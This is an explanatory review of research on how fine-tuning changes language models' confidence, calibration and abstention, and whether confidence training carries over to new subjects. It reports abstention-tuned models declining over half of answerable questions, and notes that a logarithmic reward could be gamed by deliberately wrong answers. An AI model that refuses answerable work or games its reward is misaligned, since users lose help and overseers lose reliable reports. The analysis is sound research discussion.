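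The measures can move separately when answers are longer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 30% and "It is Paris" another 30%, and fine-tuning teaches it to always use the short form. The probability of its written answer doubles to 60%, but the model is no more confident of the fact, since the share of samples that mean Paris stays at 60%.

Fine-tuning affects stated confidence less directly, because the model generates it as text. Training on code that contains no confidence scores gives the model no direct signal about when to write "90" and when to write "70". If the model writes "90" with a probability of 60% and "70" otherwise, its average stated confidence is 82%. If training raises the probability of "90" to 90%, the average rises to 88%, but a user who always gets the most probable output sees "90" both before and after training.

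### Twelve confidence scores on the tuned tasks

*Confident in a Confidence Score* compares many of the hidden measures. The researchers fine-tuned six models, from the small and fairly old BART to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading questions and school math. Of the twelve confidence scores, six use token probabilities, three use agreement between outputs, and three multiply one kind by the other. To get varied outputs, the researchers used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network on each run. They did not test stated confidence, and tested each model only on the task it was tuned for.

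A translation can be partly right, so the study needs a measure that works with grades of quality. It uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Starting with all the outputs, it discards them one at a time, least confident first, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. With A for the area under that curve,

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

where the oracle discards the worst output first. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than discarding at random, and a negative value is worse than that. Take four translations with qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The oracle's averages run 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90. A score that wrongly discards the 0.5 before the 0.1 gives 0.55, 0.57, 0.80, 0.90, for a PRR of about 0.82.

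The paper calls this calibration, but PRR, like AUC, depends only on how the outputs rank.

The paper's headline result is that PRR got worse in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in 104. This near-even split is misleading because the paper counts every fall in PRR as a deterioration. Several of the scores, such as token entropy, rise when the model is less sure, so for them a fall in PRR is an improvement. For BART on the reading questions, for example, PRR rose by 0.63 with average token probability and fell by 0.64 with token entropy. Both scores had become better at picking out bad answers, but the paper counts one improvement and one deterioration.

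With the direction of those scores corrected, about 69% of the changes in the nine unmixed scores are improvements. (This counts the score based on METEOR, a measure of text overlap, as a measure of agreement because that is what its formula computes.) All nine moved in the same direction in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and task. The clearest exception is Gemma-2-9B on math, where the scores taken from a single run improved and all four that rely on dropout got worse. So on the tuned task, token probabilities and agreement usually improve or worsen together at ranking answers.

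The improvements are less impressive than they look, because an untuned model often wasn't attempting the task. When the researchers compared the final model with the same model after one epoch, again without reversing any scores, PRR fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two significantly.

PRR was unstable across epochs and random seeds. The largest drop from one epoch to the next, averaged over three seeds, was 0.290. A drop makes a score less useful only if the score rises with confidence, as beam ratios do, and their PRR fell by almost as much (0.279) for the Qwen model on translation. For Gemma-2-9B on translation, one score's PRR changed by an average of 0.03 after the first epoch, with a standard deviation of 0.23 across seeds. Fine-tuning twice on the same data could therefore make a confidence score more useful in one run and less useful in the other.

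### Drift in opposite directions?

The same study tested whether confidence and quality moved together on each test item after the first epoch. An item counts as relatively overconfident if confidence rose while quality fell, and relatively underconfident if confidence fell while quality rose. With average token probability, overconfident items outnumbered underconfident ones in 13 of the 18 combinations. The worst case was Llama 3.1 on the reading questions, where 51% of items were relatively overconfident and 12% were relatively underconfident. Flan-T5 was an exception on all three tasks, and on translation 80% of its items became relatively underconfident.

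When confidence is measured by agreement between outputs, the paper reports the opposite drift, towards underconfidence. If that is right, two reasonable ways of monitoring confidence could give a company contradictory warnings. But the agreement score used for this test measures how much the outputs differ, so it falls when they agree more, and the paper's description of the analysis doesn't mention reversing it. If the researchers used the score as defined, agreement rose and both measures of confidence drifted upward. The upward drift in token probability is the more reliable finding.

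Some of that drift was unrelated to quality. On the reading and math tasks, confidence was slightly higher for test items that resembled the training data. If this carries over to other subjects, fine-tuning on code would raise token probabilities more for questions about code than for questions about leases. The study can't confirm this, since even the models it fine-tuned on part of TruthfulQA were tested on the rest of the same set. The AUC of average token probability rose in four models and fell in two, ending between 0.47 and 0.64, close to chance.

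### Stated confidence after unrelated training

Prashant and colleagues come closest to what the employee sees, because they recorded stated confidence on TruthfulQA before and after training on something else. Besides training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the invented authors, they trained the same model on multiple-choice undergraduate chemistry and on following instructions in Galician, a language with little pre-training text.

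FINCH, their method for reducing forgetting, changes only the learning rate η, which it sets from a running average L̄ of the training loss:

η = min(η_base / √(L̄ + ε), 5 × 10⁻⁵)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and each new batch makes up a tenth of the average. The base rate is 10⁻⁵. A loss of 4 halves it, and a loss of 0.04 multiplies it by five, the most the cap allows.

The table shows changes on TruthfulQA relative to the untuned model. DFT is a competing method that weakens the training signal from tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

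| Trained on | Method | Accuracy (points) | Brier score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | Ordinary SFT | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| Invented authors | FINCH | −2.6 | +9.1 |
| Chemistry | Ordinary SFT | −5.9 | +1.4 |
| Chemistry | LoRA | −0.6 | +5.2 |
| Chemistry | DFT | +2.2 | +6.5 |
| Chemistry | FINCH | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| Galician | Ordinary SFT | −7.8 | +6.2 |
| Galician | LoRA | −10.7 | +12.7 |
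| Galician | FINCH | −4.0 | +3.3 |

Lost accuracy could explain the whole rise in Brier score after ordinary SFT on chemistry and on Galician. Each point of lost accuracy can add at most one point to the Brier score, and in both cases the score rises by less than accuracy falls. After ordinary SFT on the invented authors, the score rises by more than accuracy falls, but the difference is less than a point, which is too small to support a conclusion.

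The better evidence comes from rows where accuracy hardly fell. After DFT on chemistry, the model did slightly better on TruthfulQA, but its Brier score still rose by 6.5 points. LoRA and FINCH on chemistry show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In these cases, either the model's stated confidence changed or it no longer tracked which answers were right. Ordinary SFT on chemistry worsened the Brier score less than FINCH did, even though FINCH preserved accuracy much better, so we can't assume that a method that prevents forgetting also protects stated confidence.

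The LoRA results matter more for a typical company, since LoRA worsened the Brier score clearly more than ordinary SFT did on both chemistry and Galician.

The accuracy figures seem to come from a separate version of the test, and a worse Brier score doesn't show whether the model's stated confidence went up or down. The results also cover only one small model.

Prashant and colleagues gave the model questions from HaluEval, each with one correct and one invented response, and asked which response was invented. After FINCH training on the invented authors, accuracy on this test rose by 3.3 points, while stated confidence on TruthfulQA became less reliable. The two tests used different questions, so these results only suggest a gap between what the model can tell apart and what it reports. They do fit the finding of Shi, Wang and colleagues that a tuned model's activations still separated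 answerable from unanswerable questions.

### A model that became less sure

The view that fine-tuning raises confidence everywhere also has a counterexample within token probabilities. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, used LoRA to train seven models on 4,800 reading questions in six Arabic dialects. They then gave the models 100 questions of the same kind in each of six other languages. To measure how sure a model was, they took the probabilities of the four answer options and computed their entropy:

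H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits when one option has all the probability and 2 bits when all four options are equally likely. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it rose in every language, by 0.42 bits on average and by 1.05 in Amharic. Average accuracy rose by 1.3 points, which could easily be chance, and the probability of the correct answer barely changed.

Haj Ahmed and colleagues treat this as interference in a model that was already well calibrated, but the model can't have been well calibrated in Amharic. Entropy with four options can't exceed 2 bits, so the average before training was at most 0.95 bits. That means the model gave its top option a probability of at least 52% on average, but it was right 37% of the time. Becoming less confident was therefore probably an improvement in Amharic. The training itself may have caused it, since a model that is confidently wrong about some Arabic questions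 can lower its loss by spreading probability more evenly across the options.

Entropy fell in three of the seven models, the two GPT-OSS models and Qwen3-8B-Base, and rose or hardly changed in the other four. Qwen3-8B-Base was the only base model, and its entropy fell while its accuracy rose by less than a point, as the sharpening account predicts for a model that hasn't been instruction-tuned. The GPT-OSS models gained 22 and 34 points of accuracy, so much of their added confidence was justified.

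This is still weak evidence about leases, because the task was the same in every language. But it does show that fine-tuning doesn't always sharpen the model's probabilities, even for a change as small as a new language.

Another part of the study shows a problem with using token probabilities to measure confidence in any model that reasons before it answers. The untuned GPT-OSS-120B got 45% of the questions right when it had to choose an option at once and 86% when it reasoned first, so probabilities taken before the reasoning describe answers that users would not receive. Probabilities taken after the reasoning are no better, because the reasoning often names the chosen option, and that option's probability is then close to 100% whether or not it is correct. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average entropy of 0.001 bits at that point but got about one question in eight wrong. For such models, agreement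 between several complete attempts is probably a better hidden measure, though it takes more compute.

### Earlier verdicts that changed with the method

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, on two sets of questions that were not in the tuning data. It measured confidence by the probability of the whole answer and, separately, by the share of ten samples that exactly matched the model's top answer.

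| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, answer probability | ECE, matching samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, clear ones only | 51.7% → 65.8% | 0.141 → 0.098 | 0.103 → 0.137 |
| AmbigQA, many ambiguous | 44.8% → 57.6% | 0.316 → 0.356 | 0.120 → 0.137 |

For the same pair of models, answer probabilities became better calibrated on the clear questions, but sample agreement became worse. The paper states that instruction tuning worsened the calibration of answer probabilities, but its figures show this only for AmbigQA.

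Cole and colleagues also measured what share of questions a model could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80% by withholding its least confident answers. With sample agreement as the measure of confidence, this share rose after tuning from 45% to 71% on the clear questions and from 26% to 53% on AmbigQA. A user who can set a confidence threshold would prefer the tuned model despite its higher calibration error, mostly because it gets more answers right.

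A year later, Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and tuned versions of open models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on multiple-choice tests. They deliberately varied how they measured confidence in an option, using the sum of its tokens' scores, its lowest token score, or the score of its letter. They also used two error measures: ECE, which covers only the option the model favors, and static calibration error (SCE), which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy over all the options.

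With summed scores, tuning improved ECE in some cases, such as Llama-3-8B on humanities questions, but it consistently worsened SCE, sometimes only negligibly. With the lowest token score, even SCE improved by 1 to 6% for two models on two common-sense tests. With option letters, SCE worsened for every model on every test.

Oh and Hwang regard that last combination as the strictest and conclude that tuning does harm calibration. Using letters makes sense because options such as "2.2 × 10¹¹ kg" and "2.2 × 10¹⁴ kg" share most of their tokens, and the summed scores partly reflect that overlap. But there were exceptions when confidence was measured by the lowest token score, and even the strictest combination measures only confidence in options that the test supplies, whereas someone asking an assistant about a lease doesn't supply a list of options.

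### Which claims survive a change of measure

There is fairly good evidence that released assistants are worse calibrated than their base models. In the six pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the assistants had higher calibration error for both option probabilities and stated percentages. Those assistants had training beyond instruction tuning. Flan-PaLM had only instruction tuning, and its results were mixed, which is another reason to suspect that the later stages of training cause much of the increase in error.

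The evidence does not support the general claim that narrow fine-tuning raises confidence on unrelated subjects. Support for that claim comes from token probabilities, which moved in both directions in the Arabic experiment. The TruthfulQA results show that stated confidence became less reliable, but not whether it rose or fell. The claim may still hold for some kinds of training, but a rise in token probabilities is not enough to show that stated confidence also rises.

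Findings about lost facts and lost abstentions have less of this problem because they don't rely on a confidence score, but they can still depend on how the model is tested. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that a model can favor the true option in a list and still write a false answer. A claim that knowledge survived fine-tuning should therefore specify whether the test used option probabilities or written answers.

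Several kinds of test, including the classifier on activations and the HaluEval comparison, support the claim that a fine-tuned model keeps some internal sign of what it doesn't know. A company that runs its own model could read that signal and flag doubtful answers, but an employee who sees only the text can't use it.

For that employee, the company has to check the stated numbers directly. It could collect 200 lease answers that the tuned model labels "90% sure" and have a lawyer mark them. The standard error would be about two percentage points, small enough to tell whether such answers are still right 90% of the time or only 80%.

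## Does training a model to report uncertainty carry over to other domains?

If the lawyer finds that answers about leases labelled "90% sure" are right only 70% of the time, the company could train the model to report its confidence more accurately. The company can't collect marked answers on every subject its employees might ask about, so the training would have to carry over from a few subjects to the rest.

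Whether training a model to report uncertainty carries over to other domains also bears on how the damage from narrow fine-tuning spreads. If a model has one general mechanism for reporting confidence, training it to report uncertainty well on trivia should improve its reports about leases as readily as bad training on code harms them. If it has a separate mechanism for each kind of question, both effects should stay within the domain it was trained on.

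A fall in calibration error on a new subject isn't enough to show a general mechanism. Most models are overconfident, so one that had only learned to state lower confidence would look better calibrated on almost any subject. A rise in AUC is stronger evidence, because it requires the model to get better at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

### Confidence targets built from repeated answers

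Steyvers and colleagues built their training targets from the model's own answers. GPT-4.1-mini answered each question ten times, and its consistency s was the share of answers that matched the most common one. They then looked up a(s), the accuracy of the most common answer across all questions with that consistency, and set

target confidence = a(s) + ε

where ε is random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction. On MMLU-Pro, for example, eight matching answers out of ten might give a target of only about 35%. The model learned to write its most common answer, right or wrong, followed by the target.

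The model was trained on MMLU-Pro, grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and trivia questions (TriviaQA), first separately and then together. The model trained on all three answered questions about law (LegalBench), medicine (MetaMedQA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Test questions | Trained on | ECE, before → after | AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
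| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.83 |
| LegalBench | All three | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| MetaMedQA | All three | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA | All three | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |

AUC rose on all three new subjects, so the model had learned to do more than state lower numbers. But the gains were much smaller than on the training subjects, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse. An AUC of 0.63 on law is not far above chance, so the employee with the lease would get only limited help in spotting wrong answers.

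### How ranking can improve while calibration gets worse

The table below uses invented data to show how AUC and ECE can diverge in this way. A model answers 100 questions before and after confidence training and gets 80 right both times.

| Group | Answers | Stated before | Right before | Stated after | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident | 60 | 95% | 54 | 70% | 57 |
| Less confident | 40 | 85% | 26 | 50% | 23 |

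AUC rises from 0.69 to 0.78 because more of the errors now fall in the less confident group. ECE also rises, from 0.11 to 0.18, because the model has gone from 11 points too confident to 18 points too cautious.

Something like this probably happened on TruthfulQA. The values of a(s) come from the training questions, which were hard for the model, partly because Steyvers and colleagues had removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed. If the untuned model was overconfident throughout, it got at most a quarter of the GSM8K questions right. Its small starting error on TruthfulQA suggests that it was right far more often there, so confidence levels suited to the training questions would be too low. The format may have added to the problem, because TruthfulQA had two options per question. A model that picks the option it favors should never report less than 50% confidence on such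 questions, but the math and trivia questions had no such minimum.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. When they used raw consistency as the target, without the lookup, ECE on GSM8K ended at 0.37 instead of 0.04, but AUC was slightly higher (0.79 compared with 0.76). The ranking of the answers therefore came from consistency, and the lookup only set how high or low the confidence numbers were.

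Confidence levels that are consistently too high or too low are fairly easy to correct. With a few hundred marked lease answers, the company could find out that answers given "70%" confidence are right about 95% of the time, and relabel the output. Relabelling can't fix a poor ranking, where the model is often more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

### Rating one answer and comparing two

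Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on either task did not improve the other, as it should have if both used the same mechanism. After training on comparisons, the model's ratings of single answers on the three new subjects had the same average ECE as before, and AUC fell by 0.02, which could be chance. After training on single ratings, its comparisons agreed slightly less with its own consistency.

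This is evidence against a single reporting mechanism, but a single internal signal could still exist. A model might learn to express that signal as a number without learning to use it in a comparison.

Variety in the training data helped. Comparison training on one dataset carried over poorly to the other two and sometimes made performance there worse, while training on all three improved comparisons on new subjects. Training on both single ratings and comparisons gave the best single ratings overall, with an ECE of 0.15 on law and medicine and 0.13 on TruthfulQA, although the jointly trained model presumably also saw more examples. Joint training also improved Llama-3.1-70B's ratings, but its comparisons were worse than they were after comparison training alone.

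### The errors a trained model still misses

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated which signal a model learns to use when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. They trained ten open models, using LoRA and a linear probe that turned each model's final activations into a confidence score. The questions were multiple-choice items from science, medicine and arithmetic, and each model predicted its accuracy before answering. On topics held out of training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence scores the untrained models wrote.

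Accuracy here means the probability the model gives to the right option. Yax and colleagues compared it with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

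After training, the models' confidence tracked accuracy most closely on questions similar to the training data, but tracked consistency more closely on more distant questions. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on arithmetic, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also shifted to tracking consistency on science and medical questions.

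The undetected errors are therefore the ones the model makes consistently. On many medical questions, it reliably chose the same wrong option and still predicted a high chance of success. Narrow fine-tuning could easily create such errors. If learning about invented towns makes a model place Milan in Greece every time, a confidence report based on consistency will still be high.

A probe produced these models' confidence scores, and the adapted versions could no longer answer questions, so the experiment doesn't show what confidence they would report to a user. But its results match those of Steyvers and colleagues well. A signal based on consistency is available for any question, which would explain why AUC rose on every new subject. Learning how often the model is right requires experience with similar questions, and without that experience the scores can be too high or too low overall.

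### Knowing what is hard in general

A model might report sensible confidence just by recognizing questions that most models find hard, without assessing its own knowledge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested for this in 20 models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without giving them any confidence training. Before attempting a question, each model predicted whether it could answer it, yes or no. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they predicted yes.

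In the most direct test, Moran and Whiting compared pairs of models to see whether a model that answered yes when asked if it could solve a problem did better on it than one that answered no. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the relationship is perfect. On general-knowledge questions the average τ was 0.037, and even this weak relationship disappeared among pairs with similar overall accuracy. Math looked like an exception only because reasoning models were solving the problem first and then reporting whether they had succeeded.

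They also asked one model per benchmark (two on general knowledge) for the same judgment 20 times and compared its share of yes answers with the average judgment of all the models. The group average predicted the model's success better in six of seven comparisons and about equally well in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the group average had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the model's own judgments. This is weaker evidence than the pairwise test because averaging over many models removes errors that repeated samples from one model share.

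A yes-or-no question is also a coarse measure, and the model's final answer may not reflect all of its self-knowledge. A simple classifier that counted features such as hedging words in the question and the model's reasoning predicted success on legal questions with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model's own judgments. But unlike the model, the classifier had learned from graded answers.

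If confidence reports mostly track general difficulty, they should carry over to new subjects fairly well, because obscure names and complicated wording signal difficulty in both law and medicine. But they would help little in detecting the side effects of fine-tuning. A question about leases looks no harder after a model has been tuned on code, so a model that could no longer answer it would still report its old confidence. Repeating the pairwise test on models trained by the method of Steyvers and colleagues would show whether confidence training makes the reports more specific to the model.

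### Rewarding correct answers, with and without confidence

Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner comparison of good and bad training, because an experimenter can keep the questions the same and change only the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with the base model Qwen2.5-7B. One version earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also stated a confidence q and lost points according to its Brier score:

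reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

A logarithmic penalty is also lowest on average when q = p, but the model could score higher by giving wrong answers on purpose. An answer with even odds of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would score 0.

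Damani and colleagues trained models on HotpotQA in one experiment and on math in another. They tested the HotpotQA models on six other datasets, including math, science and trivia, and the math models on five datasets, including trivia and science.

| Training | Trained task: accuracy | Trained task: ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA comparison) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
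| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| None (math comparison) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Math, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Math, with confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The row for HotpotQA with the correctness-only reward matches the scores of a model that states 100% confidence every time. Before training, the model's accuracy on the other tasks was 53.3% and its ECE was 0.40, so its mean confidence there was at most about 94%. Its stated confidence therefore seems to have risen by at least six points on subjects outside the training, with almost no change in accuracy. This is direct evidence of a general rise in stated confidence, which the supervised experiments did not provide, though it comes from reinforcement learning on a base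 model.

The reward that included confidence had a larger effect in the opposite direction, nearly halving ECE on the other tasks. A model that starts at around 93% confidence has little room to become more confident, so this difference doesn't show that training that improves calibration carries over more easily than training that worsens it. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its ECE on the other tasks only from 0.46 to 0.39.

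Even so, the HotpotQA model's ECE was seven times as high on the other tasks as on HotpotQA. Confidence training can also lower accuracy. When Damani and colleagues added a short supervised stage before the math training, ECE on the other tasks fell further, to 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks dropped to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model.

### When the reward fixes only the average

The same reward doesn't always improve ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B on math and found that ECE fell but AUC did not rise, the reverse of the TruthfulQA result. The model's typical stated confidence changed, but it didn't get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It scored 39.1% lower on one math test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

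They trace the problem to the numbers the model wrote before training, when fewer than 5% of its responses stated a confidence below one half. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. If the model writes the confidence value i with probability πᵢ, the slope of the average reward with respect to that value's score is

slope = πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where uᵢ is the average reward for writing that value and J is the average over all values. Since uᵢ and J differ by at most 1, a value that the model writes once in a thousand answers gets a push of at most 0.001, however well it would fit.

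As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, with training targets spread evenly from low to high. This stage improved both calibration and AUC with five reinforcement learning methods, on math and on general reasoning tasks outside the training data.

Two other studies suggest that the benefit is smaller when the new domain is less like the training domain. In *CALIBER* (2026), calibration gains from math training carried over to science and trivia questions, but the paper treats SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a separate and more extreme case. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a separate calibrator for AI agents and finds that it transfers best between tasks that require similar kinds of reasoning.

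### Training models to produce distributions

A model can also report uncertainty by listing several possible answers with a probability for each. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to do this with a version of the same reward. On medical diagnosis, the probability it gave its top answer was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01. On HotpotQA questions with missing information, the ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give a single answer and a confidence.

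The model tended to make its three probabilities add up to 100%, although the right answer was among its three candidates less than 30% of the time. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a habit from before the training, which reinforcement learning could in principle have overcome but didn't. They tested each model on the kind of question it was trained on, so the result shows that a reporting habit can persist through training, but not whether the training carries over to other domains.

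Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested carry-over for a skill other than reporting uncertainty. They trained 12 models to produce random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt, such as a Gaussian with a given mean. Sampling errors fell by a factor of two to four on kinds of distribution not used in training. The models also gave more varied answers when asked for things like a random city or animal. In Qwen3-14B, the share of distinct answers among 100 samples rose from 11% to 49% with one version of the training.

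Baldelli and colleagues state that the ability to choose randomly is separate from calibration about knowledge. A model can be good at choosing a random city but bad at judging whether it knows a country's capital. Their result still matters when confidence is measured by repeated sampling. If such training also made answers to factual questions more varied, measured confidence would fall even if the model had lost no knowledge. Their tests of general ability wouldn't have detected this because they used only each model's most probable output, though they did show a clear loss on grade-school math.

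### The cost of training models to abstain

Abstention training has the same problem as confidence training, because a model can learn to abstain more often without learning when to. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search an older copy of the game's wiki, which covered 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about features documented only later, so the right response was to say that the information was missing.

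Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain, did so on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it also declined 56.4% of the answerable questions, 33 points less than its rate on unanswerable ones. This gap could have been as large as 36 points before fine-tuning, so the tuning may not have widened it.

Thakur and colleagues found the same trade-off in two other models tuned to abstain, and concluded that fine-tuning moves a model along the trade-off without improving the trade-off itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones, so a model can abstain on most unanswerable questions without refusing most answerable ones. But Gemini is probably much larger than Trust-Align, so the comparison doesn't show what better training could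 do for a small model.

Training a model to abstain can therefore restore the abstention it accidentally lost after training on answers alone, even in subjects as remote as a video game. But an assistant that declined more than half of the lease questions it could answer would be of little use to the employee.

### What this implies for a single mechanism

Training a model to rate answers didn't help it compare questions, and better ranking on TruthfulQA didn't come with better calibration, so a single mechanism probably doesn't handle every confidence report. Models don't seem to learn a separate habit for each subject either, because two rewards applied to the same HotpotQA questions moved confidence on math, science and trivia in opposite directions.

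The results fit together better if a model's report of uncertainty has two parts. One is a signal, available on any subject, that ranks answers by consistency or apparent difficulty. The other is a learned rule for turning that signal into a number or a decision to abstain. Training on a few subjects can change the rule for every subject, even those the new rule doesn't suit. The effects of good and bad training would then spread in the same way. A shift in the model's general disposition might also spread this way if it makes the model state everything with more confidence.

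Lost knowledge is different, because the signal may not reflect it. If a company gave its model good confidence training and then fine-tuned it on code, the company could not rely on that training to reveal new errors about leases, because the values of a(s) would describe the model before fine-tuning. It would be safer to do the confidence training after fine-tuning, using fresh samples from the tuned model, including some on lease questions.
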